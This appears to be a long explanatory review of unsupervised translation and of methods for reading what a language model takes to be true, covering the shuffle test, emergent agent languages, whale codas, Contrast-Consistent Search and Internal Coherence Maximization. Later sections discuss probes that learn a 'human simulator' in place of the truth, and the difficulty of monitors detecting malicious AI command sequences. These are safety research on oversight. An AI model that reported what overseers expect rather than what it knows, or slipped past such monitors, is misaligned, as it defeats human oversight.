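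At first the model mostly copied either a word from the examples or the word it was supposed to translate. Copying works for words that are the same in both languages, such as "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. But it can also cause errors. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model copied the first few letters and wrote "irréparable". It began to translate words that share no word pieces with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens. By the end of training, at about 37 billion, it was right 32.1% of the time.

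Körner and colleagues then replaced the six middle layers of the finished model (layers 11–16 of 24) with those from an earlier copy. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy, although the earlier copy itself did much worse. The middle layers had by then learned most of what they would contribute, but the layers around them could not yet use it.

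This is direct evidence that a model can have an ability that its answers don't show. It doesn't show that the ability came from separate texts, because Körner and colleagues left small amounts of accidental parallel text in the training data. Putting only the first ten layers into an earlier copy also improved its translations, so those layers contributed to the improvement too.

The copying results also make it harder to tell apart the two failures in Shao and colleagues' models. Körner and colleagues suggest that, later in training, their model copies the source word when it has no better answer. If Shao and colleagues' model did the same, some of its English answers reflected missing knowledge, and a better prompt would not have fixed them.

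### Learning to translate Xhosa from Xhosa text

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models translate by converting a sentence into a representation that does not depend on the language, called an interlingua, and then writing it out in the other language. If this is right, a model that already handles English well should translate Xhosa better simply by learning more Xhosa.

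To test whether language models learn to translate from separate texts, researchers further trained two existing models on 100 million tokens. They trained one version of each model on unpaired text, four-fifths of it Xhosa, and another on sentences paired with their translations. For Llama-3.1-8B, unpaired text raised the Xhosa-to-English translation score from 16.8 to 24.8, and paired text raised it to 24.9. For the smaller TinyAya-3B, unpaired text raised the score from 23.5 to 26.6, and paired text raised it to 27.8. Unpaired text therefore produced 99% as much improvement as paired text in Llama and 73% as much in TinyAya.

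These figures probably slightly overstate how useful unpaired text is compared with paired text, because about half of the paired text was English, so the models trained on it saw much less Xhosa. Even so, the result shows that learning more about one language can greatly improve a model's translations.

Brinton and colleagues also found that a few attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, mattered most for translation, and that these were largely the same for all 56 translation directions among eight languages. Disabling them also made the models worse at answering multiple-choice questions in a single language. How well a model answered such questions in each of the two languages predicted much of the variation in BLEU, and adding a term for the particular language pair hardly improved the prediction.

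The prediction that a model will translate best between the languages it knows best is less informative than it looks, because it would tend to hold even if the model had learned entirely from translations that happened to be in its training text. In PaLM's training text, the languages with the most text also had the most translated pairs with English (a correlation of 0.94).

More importantly, both models could already translate some Xhosa before the experiment, and they had surely seen parallel text in many languages. Brinton and colleagues say that such text may be necessary for a shared representation to form. The models were therefore like a linguist who already translates between many languages and learns one more, whereas the Klingon model would have to form the first connection between languages.

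### Can a model align sentences without knowing what the words mean?

Shao and colleagues' models trained without bilingual documents translated poorly, but they still represented a sentence and its translation in very similar ways. Across 3,000 sentences and their translations, a sentence's middle-layer activations were closest to those of its own translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the models trained on all the text.

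One explanation is that the models have the knowledge needed to translate but can't express it. A model might represent the meaning of an English sentence in the same form as that of its German equivalent, without having learned to write German from that form when the input is English. Parallel documents would then mostly teach it to use knowledge it already has. The experiments with layers from different points in training show that this can happen, at least for a while.

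The rival explanation is that matching sentences is so easy that a model could align them well without knowing what many of the words mean. Picking one sentence out of 3,000 takes less than 12 bits, and a name, a number and a rough topic could supply most of that. A model could match "The students should receive a grant immediately" with its German translation without representing "immediately" at all, as long as the list contained no other sentence about students and grants. It could also match every sentence about a "great success" while confusing "great" with "minor".

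Shao and colleagues' measurements favour this second explanation. When they repeated the test with 2,000 pairs of single words, removing bilingual documents lowered the share of correct matches from 68.7% to 55.1% in the middle layer and from 40.7% to 19.7% in an earlier layer. Word matching therefore suffered much more than sentence matching, which fits the missing details in the translations.

But it doesn't explain everything. The models had seen almost no translations, yet they still matched more than half of the words correctly in the middle layer, where guessing would have matched one in 2,000. Given that, a score of 7.7 for the German answers seems surprisingly low. Some of the drop may still come from the models failing to use what they had learned.

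Han and colleagues' method could help to measure how much the model already knows. Someone could take the model trained without bilingual documents, have it translate many sentences, keep the answers in the right language, and train it briefly on those with back-translation. If the score quickly rose to about 20, as it did when Shao and colleagues restored the parallel documents, the model already had most of the knowledge. If it began to answer in German every time but still wrote "family" for "kids", it probably hadn't learned the difference between the two, or at least this method couldn't bring it out. Longer training would make the result harder to interpret, because back-translation can also teach a model things it did not know.

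## Judging a translator with no reference: animal calls and machine-made languages

Shao and colleagues had reference translations to score against, so they could measure how much worse their models translated without bilingual documents. Nobody has a reference translation of a sperm whale's calls, and probably nobody ever will. Project CETI, a nonprofit that studies sperm whales off Dominica in the Caribbean, wants to translate those calls, so it needs another way to tell a working translator from one whose output is made up.

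Fluency is a poor guide to whether a translation is correct. *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) gives the example of a Wikipedia article in Santali, an Indian language, about a disused railway line in Patna. GPT-3.5 translated it as an essay on wild animals, GPT-4 as an account of the Sarna religion, and GPT-5 as a history of the railway. A reader who knows no Santali could not tell which was right.

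Asking a language model to rate the English on its own did not reliably identify bad translations. Over 94% of the translations by GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini received at least 90 points out of 100, and the smaller model did better. Yet many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored 0 when compared with the English version of the article.

### The shuffle test

Paradise and colleagues propose using the order of a conversation instead. They divide it into turns and translate each turn without showing the translator the others, because a translator that saw the whole conversation could invent a coherent story. A judge then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns in a random order, and picks the version that makes more sense. A translator that invents its output can make each turn fluent, but it can't make one turn answer another that it never saw.

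A conversation with k turns has k! − 1 wrong orders. The score is

(wrong orders that make less sense than the true one) / (k! − 1),

so a judge who can only guess gives about 0.5. The table shows a four-turn exchange between a young whale and its mother, adapted from the paper, with two wrong translations added:

| Speaker | Correct | Invented turn by turn | Consistently swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
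| Calf | Let's dive soon. | A ship is passing. | Let's sing soon. |
| Mother | We came up only ten breaths ago. | My sister is asleep. | We fell silent only ten waves ago. |
| Calf | It was fifty breaths. | The squid were small. | It was fifty waves. |
| Mother | Ten more breaths, then. | I remember the storm. | Ten more waves, then. |

Four turns can be arranged in 23 wrong orders. In the correct translation, "It was fifty breaths" contradicts the line before it, and "Ten more breaths, then" resolves the disagreement. If the judge finds the true order more sensible than 21 of the 23 others, the score is 21/23, or 0.91. The invented turns have no natural order, so they score about 0.5. The swapped translation gets every turn wrong, but "fifty waves" contradicts "ten waves" just as well, so it should also score about 0.91.

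A correct translation can also score poorly when the turns in a conversation make equally good sense in almost any order. In another example from the paper, cows keep repeating that they are here and asking where the others are, so even a perfect translator would score close to 0.5.

### How closely the score followed translation quality

To test the method, Paradise and colleagues chose ten languages that do have references but have small Wikipedias, including Santali, Lao and Yakut. They took ten articles in each that also exist in English. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of every article, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 then compared the true order of the translated paragraphs with ten random orders. It judged each pair twice, with the positions switched, because some models tend to choose whichever text comes first. On ordinary English articles, GPT-5 picked the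 true order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5, so the test would hardly have been practical with earlier models.

GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English article. Across all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Averaging the scores for each translator raised the correlation to 0.96, and averaging them for each language raised it to 0.86. The test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at judging the translation of a single article. Some of the disagreement on single articles may be noise, since the English articles are not exact translations and ten random orders are a small sample of the 719 possible.

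Whale calls may be much less like English than Santali is, so the researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens. The speakers of one are clusters of stone shards that share a single mind and talk through vibrations in the ground. For these languages, the correlation was 0.78 across translators and 0.94 across languages. But the translators received a long description of each language and its speakers' culture, which nobody has for whales. GPT-5 also wrote the texts and judged the translations, so the aliens' conversations may follow an order that is especially natural to GPT-5.

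The mistakes in these experiments were often the kind the test detects best. When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article paragraph by paragraph, it produced a plea to prevent forest fires, a fable about a thirsty crow and a story about a man who tricks a tiger. The experiments did not include a translator designed to be consistently wrong, so the high correlations are only weak evidence that the test would detect one.

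### Coherent translations that are wrong

The shuffle test catches a translator that invents each turn, one that gives every turn the same translation, and one that loses the links between questions and answers. It misses any error that preserves those links, such as the swap from diving to singing.

The test can even miss errors that make the conversation odd. Suppose a translator swaps "ten" and "fifty". The mother now says they came up only fifty breaths ago, and the calf, who wants to dive, replies that it was ten, which undermines its own request. But every shuffled version contains the same odd lines, so the true order may still make the most sense. Separately checking whether the conversation is plausible might catch this, and Paradise and colleagues suggest combining their test with others.

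GPT-5 made some of these less obvious errors. In one of its translations of the railway article, a minister took up the renewal of the line in 1962–63, while in another he had two new roads built. One version has a restarted train service and the date July 2004, and the other has work on a new track beginning in July 2005. The two versions can't both be accurate, but both present the events in a sensible order.

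A translator could also pass by detecting where a turn belongs without capturing what it means. Paradise and colleagues point out that if segments began with increasing numbers, translating only the numbers could earn a perfect score, though they add that anyone reading the output would notice. The problem would be harder to notice if whales opened their exchanges with one type of call and closed them with another. A translator could then turn the first into "Is anyone there?" and the last into "Goodbye", make up everything in between, and still score above 0.5.

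A translation is coherent if its parts fit together, and correct if it expresses what the source expresses. A judge can assess coherence from the English alone, but checking correctness requires evidence from outside the translation, such as what the speakers could see or what they did next.

Coherent output is still some evidence that a translator is correct, because it rules out translators that would have produced nonsense. The evidence is stronger when fewer wrong translators would also have produced coherent output. The error bounds of Goldwasser and colleagues describe cases in which few would, but a translator that consistently swaps two similar topics may seem coherent no matter how many conversations the judge reads.

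### Translating languages that machines invented

Artificial agents can provide a language that no human has spoken, along with a record of what each message was about. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of neural networks to play a guessing game. A sender sees a photograph and transmits six symbols, each from a set of 64. A receiver uses the message to pick the photograph from ten candidates. The symbols start with no meaning, and training rewards the pair for correct choices.

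Levy and colleagues varied the nine wrong photographs. If the target showed a giraffe, the others might show more giraffes (the Category game), other animals (Supercategory) or things from nine different categories (Inter-category), or they might be chosen at random (Random).

They then trained a translator on the messages and on English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message. The translator was a network pretrained on English that learned through denoising and back-translation, as the earlier benchmark systems did. To score it, they compared each translation with the five human captions of the photograph and kept the best match. They also used CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, to measure how well the translation fitted the photograph.

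| Game | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The Inter-category messages translated best. Levy and colleagues suspect that photographs from different categories lead the sender to identify the kind of object shown, as a human caption does. In the Category game, every candidate contains a giraffe, so identifying the animal doesn't distinguish them, and the sender may signal the camera angle or the background instead. The Supercategory messages used the widest range of symbols but were the hardest to translate. The CLIP scores differ too little between games to support any ranking.

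Human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so the best translations closed about 29% of the gap between the untrained agents and human captions. The BLEU scores are low, but the same method scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions, for which it had much less text. It translated a Chinese caption about two zebras strolling across grassland fluently but wrongly as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field".

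The comparison with untrained agents may make the method look better than it is. Captions of everyday photographs resemble one another, so a program that ignored the messages and produced stock captions would probably score well above 0.07. A stricter control would compare each translation with the captions of a different photograph. The gap between the matched and mismatched scores would show how much the translator had learned from the messages.

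Some of the detail in the translations probably came from the captions. For a woman with a tennis racket, the translator wrote "A man on a court with a tennis racket", and it described a black shirt as blue. The messages may not have specified the person's sex or the shirt's color. Fewer than 7% of the test messages were new, so the agents were mostly reusing a limited stock. The translator had learned to write complete captions, which often mention who is in the picture and what they are wearing.

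The experiment also had two advantages that a whale translator would lack. First, the captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents saw, so the subject matter matched almost perfectly. Marchisio and colleagues had found that translation could fail badly without such a match. Second, the agents' vision network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Although the agents invented their own symbols, they therefore started with partly human categories.

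Levy and colleagues also propose translating a message into English and back, then checking whether the receiver still picks the right photograph. Like any round-trip test, this would miss errors in the two translations that cancel out. A person could avoid the problem by describing the photograph in their own words and having the program translate the description for the receiver. An earlier paper, *Translating Neuralese* (2017), used a similar test in a driving game, replaying translations of a human player's messages to see how well a trained agent could work with them.

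### What the whales do

Sperm whales communicate in codas, which are short patterned groups of clicks. Maier (2026) reports in *Listening to the Deep* that about 22 types are known and that the two most common make up about two-thirds of all recordings. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) found in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* that codas also differ in the frequencies of their clicks, somewhat as vowels do. These differences fall into distinct groups, appear in exchanges between whales and can combine with different rhythms, so the whales have more possible signals than rhythm alone would give them.

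Project CETI's researchers have also linked the calls to what is happening around the whales. Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reports that several whales shortened the gaps between clicks and used one pattern more often when vessels were around. This doesn't show that the pattern refers to ships, since people also speak differently in a noisy street, and nobody yet knows what any coda means.

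These findings make the shuffle test harder to apply. If a translator used only the coda type, many turns would have identical translations, and swapping two of those turns would leave the translated conversation the same. The frequency patterns might add enough variety, if they matter to the whales.

According to ynet's *מחקר ישראלי* (2026), an Israeli news report, a study led by Tel Aviv University researchers found that even advanced models struggle to identify the meanings that animals give to sounds. Similar sounds can carry different messages, and different sounds can carry the same message. A model trained on recordings may group calls by how they sound, but how the animals respond is what matters.

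The usual way to find out is playback. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, a review of research on crows and their relatives, calls it the "gold standard" and describes two steps. Researchers first record the circumstances in which animals make a call. They then play the recording when those circumstances are absent and see whether listeners respond as predicted. Researchers can't tell from observation alone whether listeners are responding to an alarm call or to the leopard that caused it.

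The experiment in *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* used a hidden loudspeaker to play leopard calls and snake calls to ten monkeys. The monkeys heard some calls with no predator in sight and others after seeing a model leopard or snake. In some trials the call did not match the model animal, so the researchers could compare the influence of the call with that of the context. A translator that exchanged "leopard" and "snake" could pass the shuffle test, but it would predict the wrong response to both calls.

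Playback has limits too. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* notes that it works well for alarm calls and immediate reactions such as fleeing. It would reveal much less about a remark that requires no action. A response may also fit several meanings. Running up a tree, for example, would fit both "leopard" and "climb". Playback can also harm animals. Paradise and colleagues cite experiments in which male sperm whales broke off dives after hearing killer whale sounds, and song sparrows exposed to predator sounds raised 40% fewer young.

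### Whether interaction is necessary

Paradise and colleagues argue that playback may be unnecessary in the early stages. They compare two ways of choosing a translator from a family of candidates, both meant to minimize a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how implausible the translations are. The loss can use observations such as location or feeding, or it can be the fraction of shuffled orders that look at least as sensible as the true order.

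They give the interactive method a generous advantage. Each of its n experiments reveals b bits about which candidate is best, so together they can find the best of 2^(bn) candidates. Suppose one passive recording costs a fraction ε of an experiment, and the observers may spend only 1/c of the experimenters' budget. They can then afford n / (εc) recordings. With at least 99% probability, the loss of the translator they choose exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

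√(εc(3b/2 + 10/n)).

If recordings cost 1/2,400 as much as experiments and the observers have a quarter of the experimenters' budget, they get 600 recordings for each experiment. With b = 1 and many experiments, the gap is at most about 0.05. A gap that size hardly matters while every translator is poor, but it could matter once the best ones are nearly perfect.

The argument assumes that both methods use the same loss. Experiments then only help to find the candidate that scores best, and if a consistently swapped translator scores as well as the correct one, neither method can distinguish them. Researchers who favour playback, however, want to use it to obtain evidence that recordings do not contain. Paradise and colleagues partly agree, and say interaction may be particularly useful in several cases, including fine distinctions and questions about what would happen in other circumstances.

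Researchers can interact with a neural network easily and without disturbing any animals. They can change an activation and see what the model does, as Leino and Tiedemann did when they made a model continue an English story in Finnish. Such a test can distinguish two interpretations of an activation only in situations where they imply different behaviour. In the diamond vault, researchers could create such a situation by tampering with the camera themselves, because they would then know the answer without relying on the video.

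## Experiments with hidden labels: finding what a model takes to be true

Researchers can test methods for reading a model's judgements in the same way they test unsupervised translators. They choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the method and use them only for scoring. Most of these experiments use yes-or-no questions, so the method only has to identify which of two statements the model takes to be true.

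### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The program turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through a language model and records the activations at the last word. The activations differ partly because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", regardless of which is true. The program removes this difference by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and doing the same for the "No" statements.

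The program then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number is meant to be the probability that the statement is true. If φ stands for the normalised activations, the probe computes

p = σ(θ · φ + b),

where θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let p⁺ be the output for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the output for the "No" statement. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the average, over all the questions, of

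[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it without deciding anything, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. These are the losses for some possible outputs on the pair about cats:

| Probe | "Yes" | "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
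| Accepts both statements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions about subjects such as film reviews and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the test material. For the other five, their unsupervised probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when they asked the models directly and adjusted the answers so that half were "yes". A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the unsupervised probe missed.

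They also put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to see whether a model would go on answering wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the most encouraging result in the paper for eliciting latent knowledge, because the activations still indicated the right answers when the output did not.

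### Swapping true and false

The last two rows of the table have the same loss. If a probe's outputs add up to 1 for every pair, replacing each p with 1 − p swaps "true" and "false" throughout without changing the loss. This is an exact symmetry, like the ones that make some translations impossible to determine.

When the outputs do not add up to 1, the original formula can even give the wrong probe a lower loss. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, have a loss of 0.02, because the second term is small only when an output is near 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrected this by making the term small when an output is near 1 as well, so that reversing the outputs never changes the loss.

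Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, first counting one of its two groups of statements as true and then the other, and reported the higher accuracy. Each test therefore used one bit of supervision from the answer key. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could show which group is the true one without labels, presumably because such a combination is false more often than its parts.

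Farquhar and colleagues proved that the ambiguity extends well beyond this one swap, to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. A probe could assign 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. With the animal property, it would correctly label "cats are mammals" as true but wrongly label "granite is a rock" as false. Both terms of the loss would still be zero, because each pair would receive one 1 and one 0.

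They also proved that one can reverse any probe's answers on any set of questions without changing the corrected loss. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions can therefore have the same loss. Negation consistency has the same weakness as round-trip consistency in translation, since correct answers must pass the test but a great many wrong ones pass too.

However, these proofs allow the probe to be any function. A real probe has to use the same direction for every statement, and most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers may not correspond to any direction. The proofs don't show which of the remaining sets training will find.

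### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the questions. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the extra word perfectly. Whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

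In another experiment, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may simply have detected whether the last word matched the one attributed to Alice, rather than representing an opinion. Probes trained with the correct labels still worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

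In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of other short texts, but didn't give her opinion of the text in question. In these examples, she refused to say that any text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they still did well on other topics. These probes behaved like the human simulator from the diamond vault, which reports what a particular person would say.

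Burns had argued that few features of a model would be as consistent as its knowledge, so people could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can satisfy the same consistency rules as the truth.

The consistency rule may have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most, does not use the rule. Yet its predictions matched those of Contrast-Consistent Search more often than would be expected from two independent methods of the same accuracy. This suggests that both methods found whatever differed most between the paired statements.

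Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove such distractions by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Ideally, the "Banana" prompts would fall into one cluster and the "Shed" prompts into another, and subtracting each cluster's average would remove the difference between them. The method had no appreciable effect in a later test with a more natural distraction, a professor's opinion.

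### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others.

Let xᵢ be a statement and yᵢ its label, true or false. The program tries to maximise

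α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions).

To calculate each probability, the program gives the model the other statements with their labels as examples and has it label xᵢ. The sum is called mutual predictability, and α sets its weight. The second part applies simple rules. For instance, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A. Without such rules, the program can get a high score by giving every statement the same label.

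The paper illustrates this with two pairs of opposite statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on a software test or writing correct code is more harmless. There are 16 ways to label the four statements, but the rules allow only four, because exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Two of those four are mixed, for example with honesty and cheating each labeled the more harmless choice, so the labels for one pair don't help to predict the labels for the other. That leaves the correct labels and their exact opposite.

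This is the true/false swap again, but here the wording of the task can resolve it. The prompt ends with "I think this claim is", and the model has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" and "true" mean, so the method can decide which label is which without being given the correct answers.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight statements labelled at random. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label that has the highest probability under the model given the others, and resolves any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks from 10 to 0.01 as the search goes on. For example, the program has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance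 when T is 1. Accepting some changes that lower the score early on helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. The program can also return to a statement and correct its label.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train or prompt Llama 3.1 models, and compared the accuracy with what other labels achieved:

| Task | Contrast-Consistent Search | Coherence search | Labels from GPT-4o | Human or official labels |
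|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | – | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

The last task comes closest to eliciting knowledge that people lack. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy. The researchers could score the model only because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

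They also compared the labels from the search with a randomly corrupted set with the same accuracy, and the labels from the search worked much better. They suspect that the errors in their labels fit the model's understanding of the task, whereas random errors do not. If so, the method may be recovering the model's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

The method can't find a preference the model has no reason to guess. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the task pointed to the sun, but it shows that the method depends on the concept already being salient to the model.

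The largest test was to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each of 5,000 pairs of responses, the program labelled which one was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on these labels then scored the assistant's responses during further training. A second assistant was trained in the same way, but with a reward model based on human labels. The two assistants did about equally well on average, with the unsupervised one better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

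Another reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus, judged the assistants, so this does not directly measure how useful or safe people would find them. On a separate test of the reward models, the one trained without human labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512. People also still had to write the description of a good response.

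### Simpler methods and leaked answers

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods did nearly as well on the same tasks. They measured how far each method closed the performance gap between a model prompted without examples and one prompted with many correctly labelled examples. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap. The labels contained no information about the answers, but the examples showed the model what kind of task it was doing.

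Their best simple method added consistency rules and bootstrapping, in which the model's answers become the examples for its next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when they trained the models on the labels. Bootstrapping closely resembles Han and colleagues' method of training a GPT-style model on its own translations. In both cases, the model seems to have already had most of the ability and needed a clear indication of the task.

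They also found hidden supervision in the test of common misconceptions. Its consistency rule, which Wen and colleagues had also used, grouped answers by their correct labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. The data put London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg in the same group, so a model that is sure London is wrong would have to mark Saint Petersburg wrong too, even if it didn't know that. The 90.9% score in the table may be partly due to this leak, which the other tasks did not have.

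Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the coherence search. On the task of comparing responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Recognizing the peak in time to stop there would have required an answer key. The search also took hours for those 256 examples, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

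The simpler methods came close to the accuracy of training on correct labels only when the training sets were small. Increasing the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy by around 10 points with correct labels. The simpler methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test the coherence search at this size. They suggest that longer training with correct labels teaches the model new things, which elicitation by definition cannot do.

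### Where the supervision comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes the supervision in such methods to the model's original training. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model. Goldwasser and colleagues' translator similarly chooses the translations that are most plausible according to a language model.

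An example from the paper shows how the most coherent set of answers can differ from the most popular individual answers. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 35% put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, but only 17.5% do both. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise for burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise for fries, but the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Similarly, a set of answers that follows one misconception throughout might be more coherent than a set that mixes it with the truth.

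Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a mixed setting in which the method also has N randomly chosen labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen answers is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ + log₂ e

and χ is the coherence of the correct answers. G is small if the model already finds the correct answers likely as a set, so the guarantee is strongest when there is least left to learn.

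The formula's guarantee is also quite weak. If the model gives the correct answers a joint probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 99% confidence takes about 42,000 labelled examples. With no labelled examples, the formula guarantees nothing, and the paper offers only a conjecture about when coherence alone is enough. The theory therefore makes it plausible that these methods work on familiar questions, but gives little assurance about answers that would surprise the model's human sources.

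### Three harder tests

The benchmarks so far had advantages that real applications may lack. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests without these advantages. They compared bootstrapping, Contrast-Consistent Search, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but did not run the full coherence search.

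One challenge added a salient feature unrelated to truth. The models had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem, and the prompt attributed one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Changing the punctuation of a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

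Features that occur naturally in text caused more serious failures. One dataset labeled political statements both by factual correctness and by left or right leaning. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked which way a statement leaned, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. On comments from news sites, most methods tended to identify toxic comments even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

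The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. Contrast-Consistent Search subtracts the average representation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's representation, and does the same for the "No" statements. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference in truth. As expected, performance dropped when the training set contained only correct maths solutions. But when it contained only incorrect ones, the probes did at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

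They also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. They measured performance as the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Someone monitoring an AI system would face a similar imbalance, since almost all of its actions would be harmless. According to Canavan and colleagues' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), performance was low even with balanced data, partly because features such as length were more salient than whether a sequence was malicious.

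The third challenge was questions without an answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences within the maths. A share near 100% is ideal, and 50% means the two kinds of statement received similar scores. Some methods judged the maths well, but every unsupervised method stayed below 60% on this measure.

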